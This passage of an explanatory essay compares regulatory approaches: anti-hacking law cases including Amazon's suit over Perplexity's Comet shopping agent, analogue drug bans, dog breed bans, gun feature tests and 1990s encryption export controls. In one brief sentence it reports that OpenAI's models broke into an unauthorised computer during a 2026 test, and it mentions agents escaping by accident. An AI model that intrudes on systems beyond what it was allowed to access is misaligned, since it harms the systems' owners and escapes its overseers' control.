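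Prosecutors tried the contract theory in a case that had little to do with hacking. In 2006 Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, took part in a hoax that used a fake MySpace profile of a boy to befriend and then insult Megan Meier, a 13-year-old neighbor, who killed herself. Local prosecutors found no state law that applied. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace kept its servers, charged Drew under the Act because the false profile broke the site's terms of service. A jury convicted her of misdemeanors in 2008. The judge overturned the verdict the next year, reasoning that the law would be unconstitutionally vague if it made every such breach a crime. Kerr had worked on her defense. Congress had written the Act in response to a hacking scare, but prosecutors used it against Drew because it was the broadest law available.

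In *United States v. Nosal*, a former executive at a recruitment firm persuaded colleagues to send him information from its confidential database, which they were allowed to use only for the firm's business. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the colleagues had not exceeded their authorized access. It observed that under the government's reading of the law, an employee who checked sports scores at work against company policy might be a criminal. The court upheld other charges in 2016 because Nosal's associates had used a current employee's password after the firm ended their own access.

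The prosecution of the programmer Aaron Swartz also raised the problem of severe penalties. Swartz had downloaded millions of academic articles from the digital library JSTOR through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network, and changed his laptop's network address when administrators blocked it. JSTOR settled with him and did not want a prosecution. Prosecutors eventually brought 13 charges, 11 of them under the Act. The charges carried a theoretical maximum of decades in prison, although prosecutors discussed a plea bargain of a few months. Swartz killed himself in January 2013, before the trial. Kerr thought the charges were a fair reading of the law because Swartz had evaded technical blocks. If that is right, a narrower definition of authorization would not have protected him, but lower penalties might have changed the case. A bill named after him proposed both changes, but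 Congress did not pass it.

The Supreme Court settled part of the argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had searched a license-plate database in exchange for money, although he was supposed to use it only for police work. By six votes to three, the Court held that a person exceeds authorized access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him. His motive for opening files he is allowed to open is irrelevant. The Court did not decide whether "off limits" refers only to technical barriers or also to written policies.

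In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public LinkedIn profiles, as the company hiQ Labs did, was probably not access without authorization under the anti-hacking law. But a lower court found that hiQ had breached its contract with LinkedIn by violating the user agreement, and hiQ accepted a permanent ban and a $500,000 judgment, as Ropes & Gray explains.

Also in 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, such as testing a system for flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. Researchers had worked under the threat of prosecution for decades, although their work makes break-ins harder. The policy is only a partial remedy, because a later attorney general can withdraw it and it does not stop companies from suing.

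### Why a broad law was useful

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled about 6,000 computers. Few people in Congress had imagined such a program when they watched *WarGames*, but the Act did not list forbidden techniques, and a jury convicted Morris under it in 1990. A law that banned only guessing passwords over the telephone would probably not have covered what he did. In 2000 the "Love Bug" virus spread around the world from Manila, and Philippine prosecutors dropped the case against the suspected author because the country had no anti-hacking law and no other law clearly applied.

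The narrower reading of the Act also has a drawback. After *Van Buren*, the Act generally doesn't cover employees who misuse files they are entitled to open, and the Office of Technology Assessment considered insiders the most dangerous group. Laws on fraud, bribery and trade secrets cover some of these employees. The best argument for a broad law is therefore that methods of attack change quickly. That argument gives much less support to making it a crime to breach a website's terms, since the site's owner can already sue over such a breach.

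### Who "accesses" a website when an AI agent does the shopping

The newest dispute concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its AI agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of its store. Perplexity continued, and declined to label the Assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon recognize and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Act and a similar California law. Amazon made a security argument, but it also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it earns money from advertising and product placement. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes AI shopping as a serious threat to the profits of companies like Amazon.

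An earlier case seemed to favor Amazon. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had willingly given that company their passwords (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). In March 2026 a federal judge in California barred the Assistant from Amazon's store. The appeals court paused that order about a week later and overturned it on August 4.

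The Ninth Circuit never reached the question of authorization. It asked who had accessed Amazon's computers in the first place, and, as WSGR Data Advisor sets out, the answer depended on how Comet works:

1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot on the user's computer and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
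4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which again communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The Act punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the court held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". It was therefore the user who had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. It warned that ordinary users might face criminal liability for using an AI browser under Amazon's theory.

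The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result. EFF argues that large companies too often use the Act to bully smaller firms that build useful tools. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues because the court had ruled only on a preliminary order.

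Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service, which could shift the legal risk from Perplexity to its customers. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue those customers. He sees no easy answer, because websites need some power to keep out hostile traffic but will claim more than they need.

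The ruling is also tied to Comet's design. The court declined to say whether a developer with more control over its agent would itself be accessing a website. ZwillGen expects this question to become more important as agents grow more autonomous (*Web Scraping Digest*, 2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* says the result could also differ if the developer's servers contact the website directly. An agent that runs on its developer's servers and works for hours without a user watching could differ from the Assistant in both respects.

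The Act fits even less well when an agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to enter, as OpenAI's models did during a test in 2026. The agent is not a person, and perhaps neither the user nor the developer intended the intrusion. Morris did not need to intend the damage his program caused to be guilty, because he had intended the program to enter other people's computers, but a developer whose agents escape by accident may have intended neither the damage nor the intrusion. Bills from 2026 on liability for agents' intrusions are meant to close this gap.

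## Bans on named drugs, dog breeds and guns since 1986

Unlike the anti-hacking law, laws on drugs, dogs and guns often name exactly what they ban. Sellers can then alter a banned product slightly and sell the new version until lawmakers add it to the list. A rule based on what a product can do avoids this problem, but people may disagree about which products have the banned effect.

### One laser under three rules

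Suppose a company sells a handheld laser, the Zapp 5, whose beam can damage an eye before the victim blinks. After several children lose part of their sight, lawmakers consider three draft bans. The first uses a list, which bans the Zapp 5 by name. The second uses a feature test, which bans any handheld laser with at least two of three features: a metal body, an adjustable lens and a rechargeable battery. The third uses an effect test, which bans any handheld laser that can injure an eye.

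| Product | Can injure an eye? | List | Feature test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zapp 5, with all three features | Yes | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Zapp 6, the same laser renamed | Yes | Legal | Banned | Banned |
| Zapp Lite, with the same beam but a plastic body and fixed lens | Yes | Legal | Legal | Banned |
| Lecturer's weak pointer, metal and rechargeable | No | Legal | Banned | Legal |
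| Clinic's tattoo-removal laser, plastic and mains-powered | Yes | Legal | Legal | Banned |

The effect test is the only draft that covers all three Zapps, but it needs an exemption for the clinic. It also doesn't specify how close the eye has to be, or for how long. Lawmakers could instead set a limit of 5 milliwatts, which a laboratory can measure. Sellers would then know what they could sell, but some would offer a 4.9-milliwatt laser, or put two such lasers in one casing. Some AI laws set a similar numerical limit on the computation used to train a model.

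### Drugs that change faster than the list

In the early 1980s, underground chemists in California were selling variants of the opioid painkiller fentanyl that no law named. A botched batch of another synthetic opioid left several users with an irreversible condition resembling Parkinson's disease. Congress responded with the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, which treats a substance meant for human consumption as a banned drug if it is "substantially similar" to a drug on either of the two strictest federal lists. Most courts require both a similar chemical structure and a similar effect, whether real or claimed.

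Chemists have no agreed measure of how similar two drugs are. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed a case because the Federal Analogue Act was too vague as applied to the drug involved. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue. Whether a drug is an analogue must therefore be decided separately in each trial. The Drug Enforcement Administration considers the Act less effective in practice than listing a drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

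Britain banned drugs mainly by listing them, sometimes by whole chemical family. In March 2010 newspapers blamed mephedrone, a legal stimulant, for the deaths of two young men in Scunthorpe. The government banned it and related compounds the next month. Toxicology tests later found no mephedrone in either man. By then shops were selling a substitute, naphyrone, which the government banned in July. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office (2018), eventually counted more than 500 new substances controlled under the main drug law, the Misuse of Drugs Act.

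Europe's early-warning system recorded 48 new psychoactive substances in 2011, 101 in 2014 and 51 in 2017. In 2025 it recorded 50, bringing the total it monitors to 1,050, according to the EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026). Worldwide, the UN drugs office, UNODC (2026), had counted 1,525 by August 2026. It estimates that a new substance lasts less than two years on average in a national market. If officials need a year to gather evidence for a ban, at least half of a typical substance's time on the market will have passed before the ban begins.

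### Britain's ban on anything psychoactive

The Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 was meant to end the need to ban new drugs one at a time. It bans the supply of any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines are exempt. Possession is a crime only in prisons and other places of custody.

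Critics warned that the definition could cover flowers, perfume and church incense (Deen, Claridge and colleagues, 2021, *Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland*). That did not happen, and the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found no evidence of harm to exempt trades. Defendants did argue that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was not psychoactive and that it was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments, but only after the law had been in force for months or years.

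The review found that 332 retailers had stopped selling new substances and another 31 specialist shops had closed. Its other results were mixed:

| Measure | Year before the Act | First year after |
|---|---|---|
| Use in the past year, ages 16–59, England and Wales | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Use in the past year, ages 16–24, England and Wales | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Adults in treatment for these drugs in secure settings, England | 3,609 | 4,816 |
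| Deaths, England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
| Deaths, Scotland | 125 | 304 |

The best evidence for the Act is that use fell while overall drug use did not. But the household survey left out prisoners and homeless people, among whom the problem persisted. Nitrous oxide use barely changed, and in 2023 the government added the gas to the list of controlled drugs. New substances also kept appearing. The Home Office suggested that producers still had a reason to invent them, because other countries used lists and Britain's older drug law carried heavier penalties.

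The early fall in deaths did not last. Deen and colleagues compared the three years before the Act with the three years after, using coroners' reports from England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Deaths in which laboratories detected new substances rose from 91 to 202, while other drug deaths rose by 8 percent. Deaths with new stimulants fell sharply, but those with synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, roughly quadrupled. The study had no comparison country, so it cannot show how many people would have died without the Act.

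Some users probably switched to older drugs. Deaths involving cocaine rose by 78 percent over the same period, and Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026), in *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, link the increase to the Act. But in their own data, cocaine detections had already risen from 264 in 2012 to 502 in 2015, before the Act began, so the link is uncertain.

Rock and colleagues make a stronger case that controls in China, which produced many of these drugs, mattered more than British ones. Mephedrone still appeared in 34 deaths in 2015, five years after Britain banned it. China banned it that October, and the number fell to 7 the next year. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act also took effect in 2016, but it did not apply to mephedrone, which was already controlled under an older law. Detections of synthetic cannabinoids fell from 112 in 2021 to 14 in 2022 after China banned whole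 families of them. The study is descriptive and includes no statistical tests. The decline in synthetic cannabinoids did not last either. The Office for National Statistics registered 95 deaths involving them in England and Wales in 2025, the most on record.

China's ban covered families defined by their chemical structure, so chemists could still design drugs outside them. Two of the 2022 detections were of CHPIATA, which has a different chemical link from the banned families. The same may be happening with opioids. China and Britain introduced broad controls in 2025 on nitazenes, a group of very potent opioids, and UNODC reports that another group, the orphines, is now spreading across continents.

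### Fentanyl's relatives

American regulators also moved from banning single drugs to banning a chemical family. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances as a class, which it defined by particular changes to the fentanyl molecule. Congress extended the order several times and made it permanent in July 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act*. The class contains thousands of chemicals, many of them untested.

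The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 defines the fentanyl-related substances it bans by their chemical structure. According to the Congressional Research Service, this approach may cover inactive substances and miss dangerous opioids unrelated to fentanyl, such as nitazenes. A 2019 bill would instead have covered drugs by their action on the opioid receptor in the brain. The 2025 law made research on banned drugs easier, but it has no quick way to lift the ban on a substance that proves harmless, and it sets mandatory minimum sentences for some offenses. The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, a lead sponsor, said the law would keep "deadly fentanyl knockoffs" out of communities. *Trump Signs HALT Fentanyl Act Into Law*, an article in the drug-policy magazine Filter, objected that some of the substances are weaker than fentanyl.

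The class-wide order seemed to discourage new variants, which police encountered much less often after 2018. But American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 74,000 in 2022. Most of these deaths involved illegally made fentanyl itself, which had been a controlled substance for decades. Deaths then fell to about 48,000 in 2024, before the permanent law existed. The ban may have solved the problem of unlisted variants, but those variants were by then a small part of the danger.

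### Pit bulls and XL Bullies

In May 1991 a pit bull terrier severely injured Rucksana Khan, a six-year-old girl in Bradford. The House of Commons took the Dangerous Dogs Bill through all its stages in a single day that June. The Act banned pit bulls and Japanese tosas, and ministers soon added two other types. Owners could keep existing dogs under strict conditions, such as having them neutered and keeping them muzzled in public.

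Pit bulls were not a recognized breed in Britain, so the Act referred to a "type", which police and courts judge mainly by a dog's measurements and appearance. A gentle mongrel whose proportions match the type can therefore be illegal. Another section made it an offense to let a dog of any breed be dangerously out of control in a public place. That rule addressed the harm directly, but prosecutors could usually use it only after a dog had frightened or hurt someone.

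Breeders later developed the American Bully XL, a large, muscular dog with pit bull ancestry, and many of these dogs fell outside the banned type. After a fatal attack in Staffordshire in September 2023, the government added the XL Bully to the list. Selling or breeding the dogs became illegal in England and Wales at the end of that year, and owning an unregistered one became illegal on February 1, 2024. Owners registered more than 50,000 dogs. In May 2024 two registered XL Bullies killed their owner in her east London home, where the dogs did not have to be muzzled.

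Studies of breed bans mostly find small effects or none:

- Raghavan and colleagues (2013) studied Manitoba, Canada, where towns and cities banned pit bulls at different times. Hospital admissions for dog bites fell from 3.47 to 2.84 per 100,000 people a year, or 18 percent. Winnipeg's rate had been 29 percent above that of Brandon, a city without a ban, and the gap narrowed to 10 percent afterwards.
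- Nilson and colleagues (2018) examined 2,622 bites treated at a hospital in Odense, Denmark, between 2002 and 2015. They found no effect from a 2010 ban on 13 breeds.
- Tulloch and colleagues (2021) found that hospital admissions for dog bites in England rose from 6.34 to 14.99 per 100,000 people between 1998 and 2018. The 1991 Act clearly did not stop this rise, but without a comparison area the figures cannot show whether it slowed it.

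Supporters of the bans reply that bite counts are the wrong measure. Removing a breed that causes 5 percent of bites can cut the total by at most 5 percent, but it might prevent many of the worst injuries. Campaigners attributed at least half of Britain's recent fatal attacks to XL Bullies. This is a serious argument, but there are too few deaths to settle it. Dogs killed about three people a year in England and Wales between 2001 and 2021, so if a ban saved one life a year, the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance. Registered XL Bullies also have years to live, which will delay any benefit from the ban. Police records for 2024 showed no overall fall in dog attacks.

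### The assault weapons ban and the magazine limit

In January 1989 a man with a semiautomatic rifle killed five children at a school in Stockton, California. In 1993 another gunman killed eight people at and around a San Francisco law firm. Congress passed a federal ban on "assault weapons" the following year. It named certain models and added a feature test. A semiautomatic rifle, which fires one shot for each pull of the trigger, was illegal if it accepted a detachable magazine and had at least two of five features:

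- a folding or telescoping stock
- a pistol grip
- a bayonet mount
- a flash suppressor, or a barrel threaded to take one
- a grenade launcher

Colt and other companies kept the pistol grip, removed the other features and legally sold rifles that fired the same ammunition just as fast. Intratec modified its TEC-9 pistol and sold it as the AB-10, for "after ban". The rifle that two snipers used to kill ten people around Washington in 2002 was also a compliant design. The rule allowed a gun to have any one of the features, including those, such as pistol grips, that supporters of the feature test argue help a shooter control rapid fire.

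California had a similar problem with the word "detachable". Its rules counted a magazine as fixed if removing it required a tool, so manufacturers fitted a catch that the shooter could press with the tip of a bullet. The legislature closed this gap in 2016, after a mass shooting in San Bernardino.

The 1994 federal law's limit on magazines was closer to a capability-based rule. It banned new magazines holding more than ten rounds, whatever gun they fit, because a shooter who has to reload more often gives people more chances to escape or intervene. In Tucson in 2011, bystanders overpowered a gunman as he tried to reload after emptying a 33-round magazine. But the law let owners keep and resell the roughly 25 million large magazines they already had, and dealers imported millions more made before the ban.

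Koper, Woods and Roth evaluated the law for the Justice Department in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004). Before the ban, only about 2 to 8 percent of gun crimes involved assault weapons. Their share of the guns police recovered then fell by 17 to 72 percent in the cities studied, but criminals' continued use of other guns with large magazines offset the decline at least through the late 1990s. The researchers expected that renewing the ban would have at most a small effect on gun violence, perhaps too small to measure. Congress let the law expire in September 2004 under its ten-year sunset clause.

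The evidence on mass shootings is somewhat more favorable to magazine limits. Klarevas, Conner and Hemenway (2019) studied 69 American shootings between 1990 and 2017 that killed at least six victims. Attacks with large magazines killed 62 percent more people on average, and shootings this deadly were more than twice as frequent where no magazine ban applied. However, attackers who plan to kill many people may choose larger magazines, and places with bans differ in their other gun laws. RAND's review *The Science of Gun Policy* finds limited evidence that magazine bans reduce mass shootings and calls the evidence on assault weapons bans inconclusive.

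Australia went much further after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. It banned most civilian ownership of semiautomatic rifles, regardless of their accessories, and bought back about 650,000 guns. Chapman, Alpers and Jones (2016) counted 13 shootings in which at least five victims died in the 18 years before the reform, and none in the next 20. They could not attribute the wider fall in gun deaths to the law, because deaths by other methods also fell.

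## Encryption export controls and the Clipper chip in the 1990s

Lawmakers can avoid the weaknesses of a list by setting a numerical limit, like the 5-milliwatt ceiling for the hypothetical laser. The United States set one for encryption in 1992. Companies could export ordinary software fairly easily if it scrambled data with a key of 40 bits or fewer, but they usually needed an arms-export license for stronger software. The limit stayed at 40 bits for more than four years as computers got faster, and the weak encryption it encouraged still endangered websites in 2015.

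### Why encryption was a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of ones and zeros, can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, and American law put it on the Munitions List with rockets and tanks. Anyone could sell or use any kind of encryption inside the United States, but exporting it required permission from the State Department. Offering free encryption software for download counted as exporting it.

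Intelligence agencies feared losing their ability to read foreign communications, and police feared losing wiretaps. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a committee of outside experts, concluded that export controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government watch and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some access whatever the rules were, so the controls could only delay the loss.

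The rules made an exception for banks, which could get strong encryption for financial transactions, and were lighter for products that only checked a user's identity. The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 agreement with software publishers. The committee found no technical analysis behind the number and thought it was probably a political compromise. The same agreement generally capped "public keys", which two computers use to agree on a secret key, at 512 bits.

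The Munitions List also made mistakes hard to correct. Officials did not have to review its items periodically, courts could not review licensing decisions, and the State Department could ignore that foreign sellers already offered the same products.

### How key length works

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or 65,536 times as many.

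In July 1998 the digital rights group EFF used a machine it had built for less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted in 1977. The search took 56 hours at 88 billion keys a second. EFF was fairly lucky to find the key after trying only about a quarter of the possibilities. Searching the same share of 40-bit keys would take about three seconds, because there are 65,536 times fewer of them. The table shows how long the same machine would need to try every key.

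| Key length | Example | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Exportable software from 1992 | 12.5 seconds |
| 56 bits | DES | 9.5 days |
| 80 bits | Clipper chip | 435,000 years |
| 128 bits | Netscape's browser, US version | About 120 billion billion years |

People broke 40-bit keys without a machine like EFF's. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the key to a message from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with one $83,000 graphics computer. Computing speed was doubling about every 18 months, so a fixed limit on key length gave users less protection each year. The Montreal Protocol also set numerical limits, but it included a procedure for revising them.

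### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with DES. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it. AT&T recalled the original model, and the government agreed to buy a large number of the new ones, which cost more than $1,000 each.

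The alternative, which the White House announced in April 1993, was the Clipper chip. It used "key escrow", meaning that somebody else held a copy of the key and would hand it over under set conditions. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) set out the requirements. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the renamed National Bureau of Standards.) A wiretapped call would have worked like this:

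1. Each chip left the factory with a serial number and its own permanent "unit key". Two escrow agents each held one part of that key, and neither part was any use alone.
2. When a call began, the two telephones agreed on an 80-bit "session key" for that call. The chips used it to encrypt the conversation with Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA.
3. The chip encrypted the session key with its unit key. It added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short value that the other chip could use to detect tampering. It then encrypted this 128-bit package, the Law Enforcement Access Field, with a "family key" common to all compatible chips.
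4. The chip sent the access field with the call. The receiving chip refused to decrypt anything until it had a valid field.
5. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could open the field with the family key and read the serial number. The escrow agents would then supply the two parts of the unit key, which unlocked the session key and therefore the conversation.

A government statement that Godwin (1994) circulated online named NIST and a division of the Treasury as the escrow agents. Both belonged to the executive branch, so the choice did little to reassure people who distrusted the government with their keys.

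NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) reported comments from 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals, nearly all of them opposed to the standard. EFF had collected and forwarded 225 of these comments, so the responses were not a representative sample of public opinion. Many people objected that nobody could properly evaluate a secret cipher. NIST replied that secrecy was essential because otherwise a manufacturer could build chips that used Skipjack without the access field.

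In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's laboratories, showed that a user could evade the Clipper wiretap without knowing the cipher. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the access field contained the right session key. It could check only a 16-bit checksum, which has just 65,536 possible values. A computer could submit made-up fields to a chip until one passed, which took about that many attempts. The other telephone would then accept the fake field, and Skipjack would still protect the call, but police who opened the field would find nothing useful.

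In its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, NIST pointed out that the trick did not expose anyone's conversations and that Blaze's own draft called a 28-minute delay too long for telephone calls. NIST added that government researchers had known a determined user could disable the access feature, but that such a person would more likely use a device without escrow. This was a reasonable defense of the chip's engineering, but it was a damaging admission about the policy because Clipper was voluntary and the criminals it was meant to catch could buy something else.

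Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even with a longer checksum. A database of everyone's keys would have attracted spies and thieves, and Clipper required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. NIST expected the escrow system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Only AT&T ever produced a full product based on Clipper. Officials then proposed variants under the name "key recovery". *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) described their technical risks and costs. The government gave up on the idea by the end of the decade, and NIST formally withdrew the Clipper standard in 2015.

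### How encryption spread anyway

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for email. Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then, prosecuting him could not have recovered the copies.

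Printed books offered a legal way to export encryption code. In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software. In 1998, EFF published the design of its DES-cracking machine only on paper, because putting it online might have been a crime.

Foreign companies sold encryption too. By March 1996 the security company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. The National Research Council committee examined some of the foreign products and found serious weaknesses. One British program, for example, accepted a key one character long. But the committee had no reason to think comparable American products were safer on average. American companies could also move development abroad. RSA Data Security announced that it would fund Chinese government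 scientists to develop encryption software.

The controls were overbroad because they also harmed Americans, whom they were not supposed to affect. Netscape gave away a 40-bit version of its browser online, where foreigners could download it, and sold a 128-bit version in American shops. Far more Americans used the free version because it was easier to get. Microsoft planned to ship a version of Windows NT with a 40-bit module worldwide, and the committee expected that many American customers would never replace it. The controls were also largely useless against some of the foreign governments that American intelligence most wanted to monitor, because those governments used their own ciphers, which were practically unbreakable.

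### Source code in court

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. According to Lawfare, the State Department refused permission for both. Bernstein sued, arguing that the First Amendment protected his code, and Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed in 1996. The government then moved commercial encryption to a different set of regulations. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Patel found those unconstitutional too in August 1997 but suspended her order while the government appealed.

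In May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision. The judges treated the rules as a licensing system for scientific publication. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked adequate safeguards, such as firm deadlines and prompt review by a court. But in September the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they did.

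Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), officials told him he could export a printed book chapter containing encryption code but needed a license to export the same code in electronic form. They had some reason for the distinction, since a computer can run an electronic file immediately, but the volunteers who scanned PGP had shown that converting printed code to electronic form was only an inconvenience.

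The trial judge ruled against Junger in 1998, reasoning that source code was made to do a job, not to communicate ideas. The Sixth Circuit reversed in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Because code also makes computers do things, the government could regulate it more easily than a political pamphlet, but it still had to show that the regulation served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard, because the rules had just changed.

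### Relaxing the controls

The National Research Council committee agreed partly with each side. It recommended that no law ban any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government relax export controls but not eliminate them. It wanted companies to be able to export 56-bit DES easily, with the limit rising as technology improved. According to Tech Monitor, it opposed aggressive promotion of key escrow but accepted pilot projects. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances, and they concluded that classified information was not essential to the debate. Their conclusion weakened the familiar defense that critics of the controls would change their minds if they knew what the agencies knew.

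The committee also predicted that DES would be good enough for most purposes for about another decade. EFF broke a DES key two years later. In January 1999, according to EFF's *Cracking DES* page, its machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers broke a key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. The committee had foreseen that DES would need replacing but underestimated how cheaply a small group could attack it.

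The government loosened the rules in three steps:

- In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. For two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery.
- In 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed stronger ones for more industries, including insurance and health care.
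- In January 2000 it let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. People could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government.

The Commerce Department still controls some encryption exports, including those to embargoed countries. In 2021 it dropped the notification requirement for most publicly available source code.

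### What the delay achieved and what it cost

The best defense of the controls is that they worked for a while. The National Research Council committee, which wanted to relax them, found that they had noticeably slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign firms offered popular software with encryption built in. A determined user could download PGP, but most people used whatever came with their computer. A few more years of readable traffic could have been very valuable to an intelligence agency, though most of the evidence about that value is secret.

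It is hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused. The committee noted that few Americans used encryption either, though they could legally buy it, and thought lack of interest was probably part of the reason. Most web browsing remained unencrypted until about 2017, long after the rules had changed.

The feared loss of wiretaps did not come soon after export controls were relaxed. Blaze cites official figures for 2010, when police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Investigators could often obtain messages or keys from a suspect's computer instead. The figures don't cover foreign intelligence, and they predate the widespread use of encrypted messaging apps, so they are weaker evidence about policing today.

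The export controls left weaknesses in web security that remained after the controls ended. To serve foreign customers, engineers in the 1990s built weaker "export-grade" encryption modes into the software that secures websites. Many servers kept these modes after 2000, because removing them could cut off old machines and few people thought anyone would use them. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit public key, which browsers with a certain bug accepted. The attacker could then break the key with about $100 of rented computing power and read or change the traffic. More than a third of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable, including the one for the NSA's public website.

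Logjam, which researchers disclosed that May, exploited a flaw in the security protocol itself. It forced a connection to use another 512-bit method, for which 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same large prime number. After a week of calculations on that number, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. The attack put about 7 percent of the million most popular websites at risk.

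Software makers fixed both problems quickly, and there is no public evidence that criminals made much use of either. Programmers share the blame, particularly for the bug behind FREAK, but attackers could not have forced a browser into export-grade encryption if nobody had built it. The harm also lasted longer than an ordinary regulatory delay, because the weakness stayed in software for another 15 years after the government lifted the rule.

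### Are AI model weights speech?

People now apply the argument from Bernstein's case to AI. If model weights are speech, a law that requires a license to publish them could be unconstitutional. The argument became more urgent in 2026, after the US government used export controls on AI models in June and began to consider limits on open-weight models. In July, Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while seeking to outlaw whatever makes such models good.

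One Lawfare article argues that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. If courts agreed, they would apply their strictest test to laws that restrict the models. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) makes a related argument that what the models write is speech, not conduct. That argument is easier to make for a chatbot's answers, which people read, than for a model's weights. Patel had emphasized that people can read source code, but hardly anyone can learn anything by reading the billions of numbers in a model's weights. Researchers do study weights with software, however, and publishing them helps others check and extend the work, so weights have some of the scientific value that the judges saw in Snuffle.

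Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free-speech objection to one proposed California safety law "quite weak", although its authors disagree about whether the law was a good idea. The encryption cases support some of that skepticism, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion and the Sixth Circuit allowed the government to regulate code for what it does. Even if model weights are speech, a narrow rule aimed at a serious danger might survive a First Amendment challenge.

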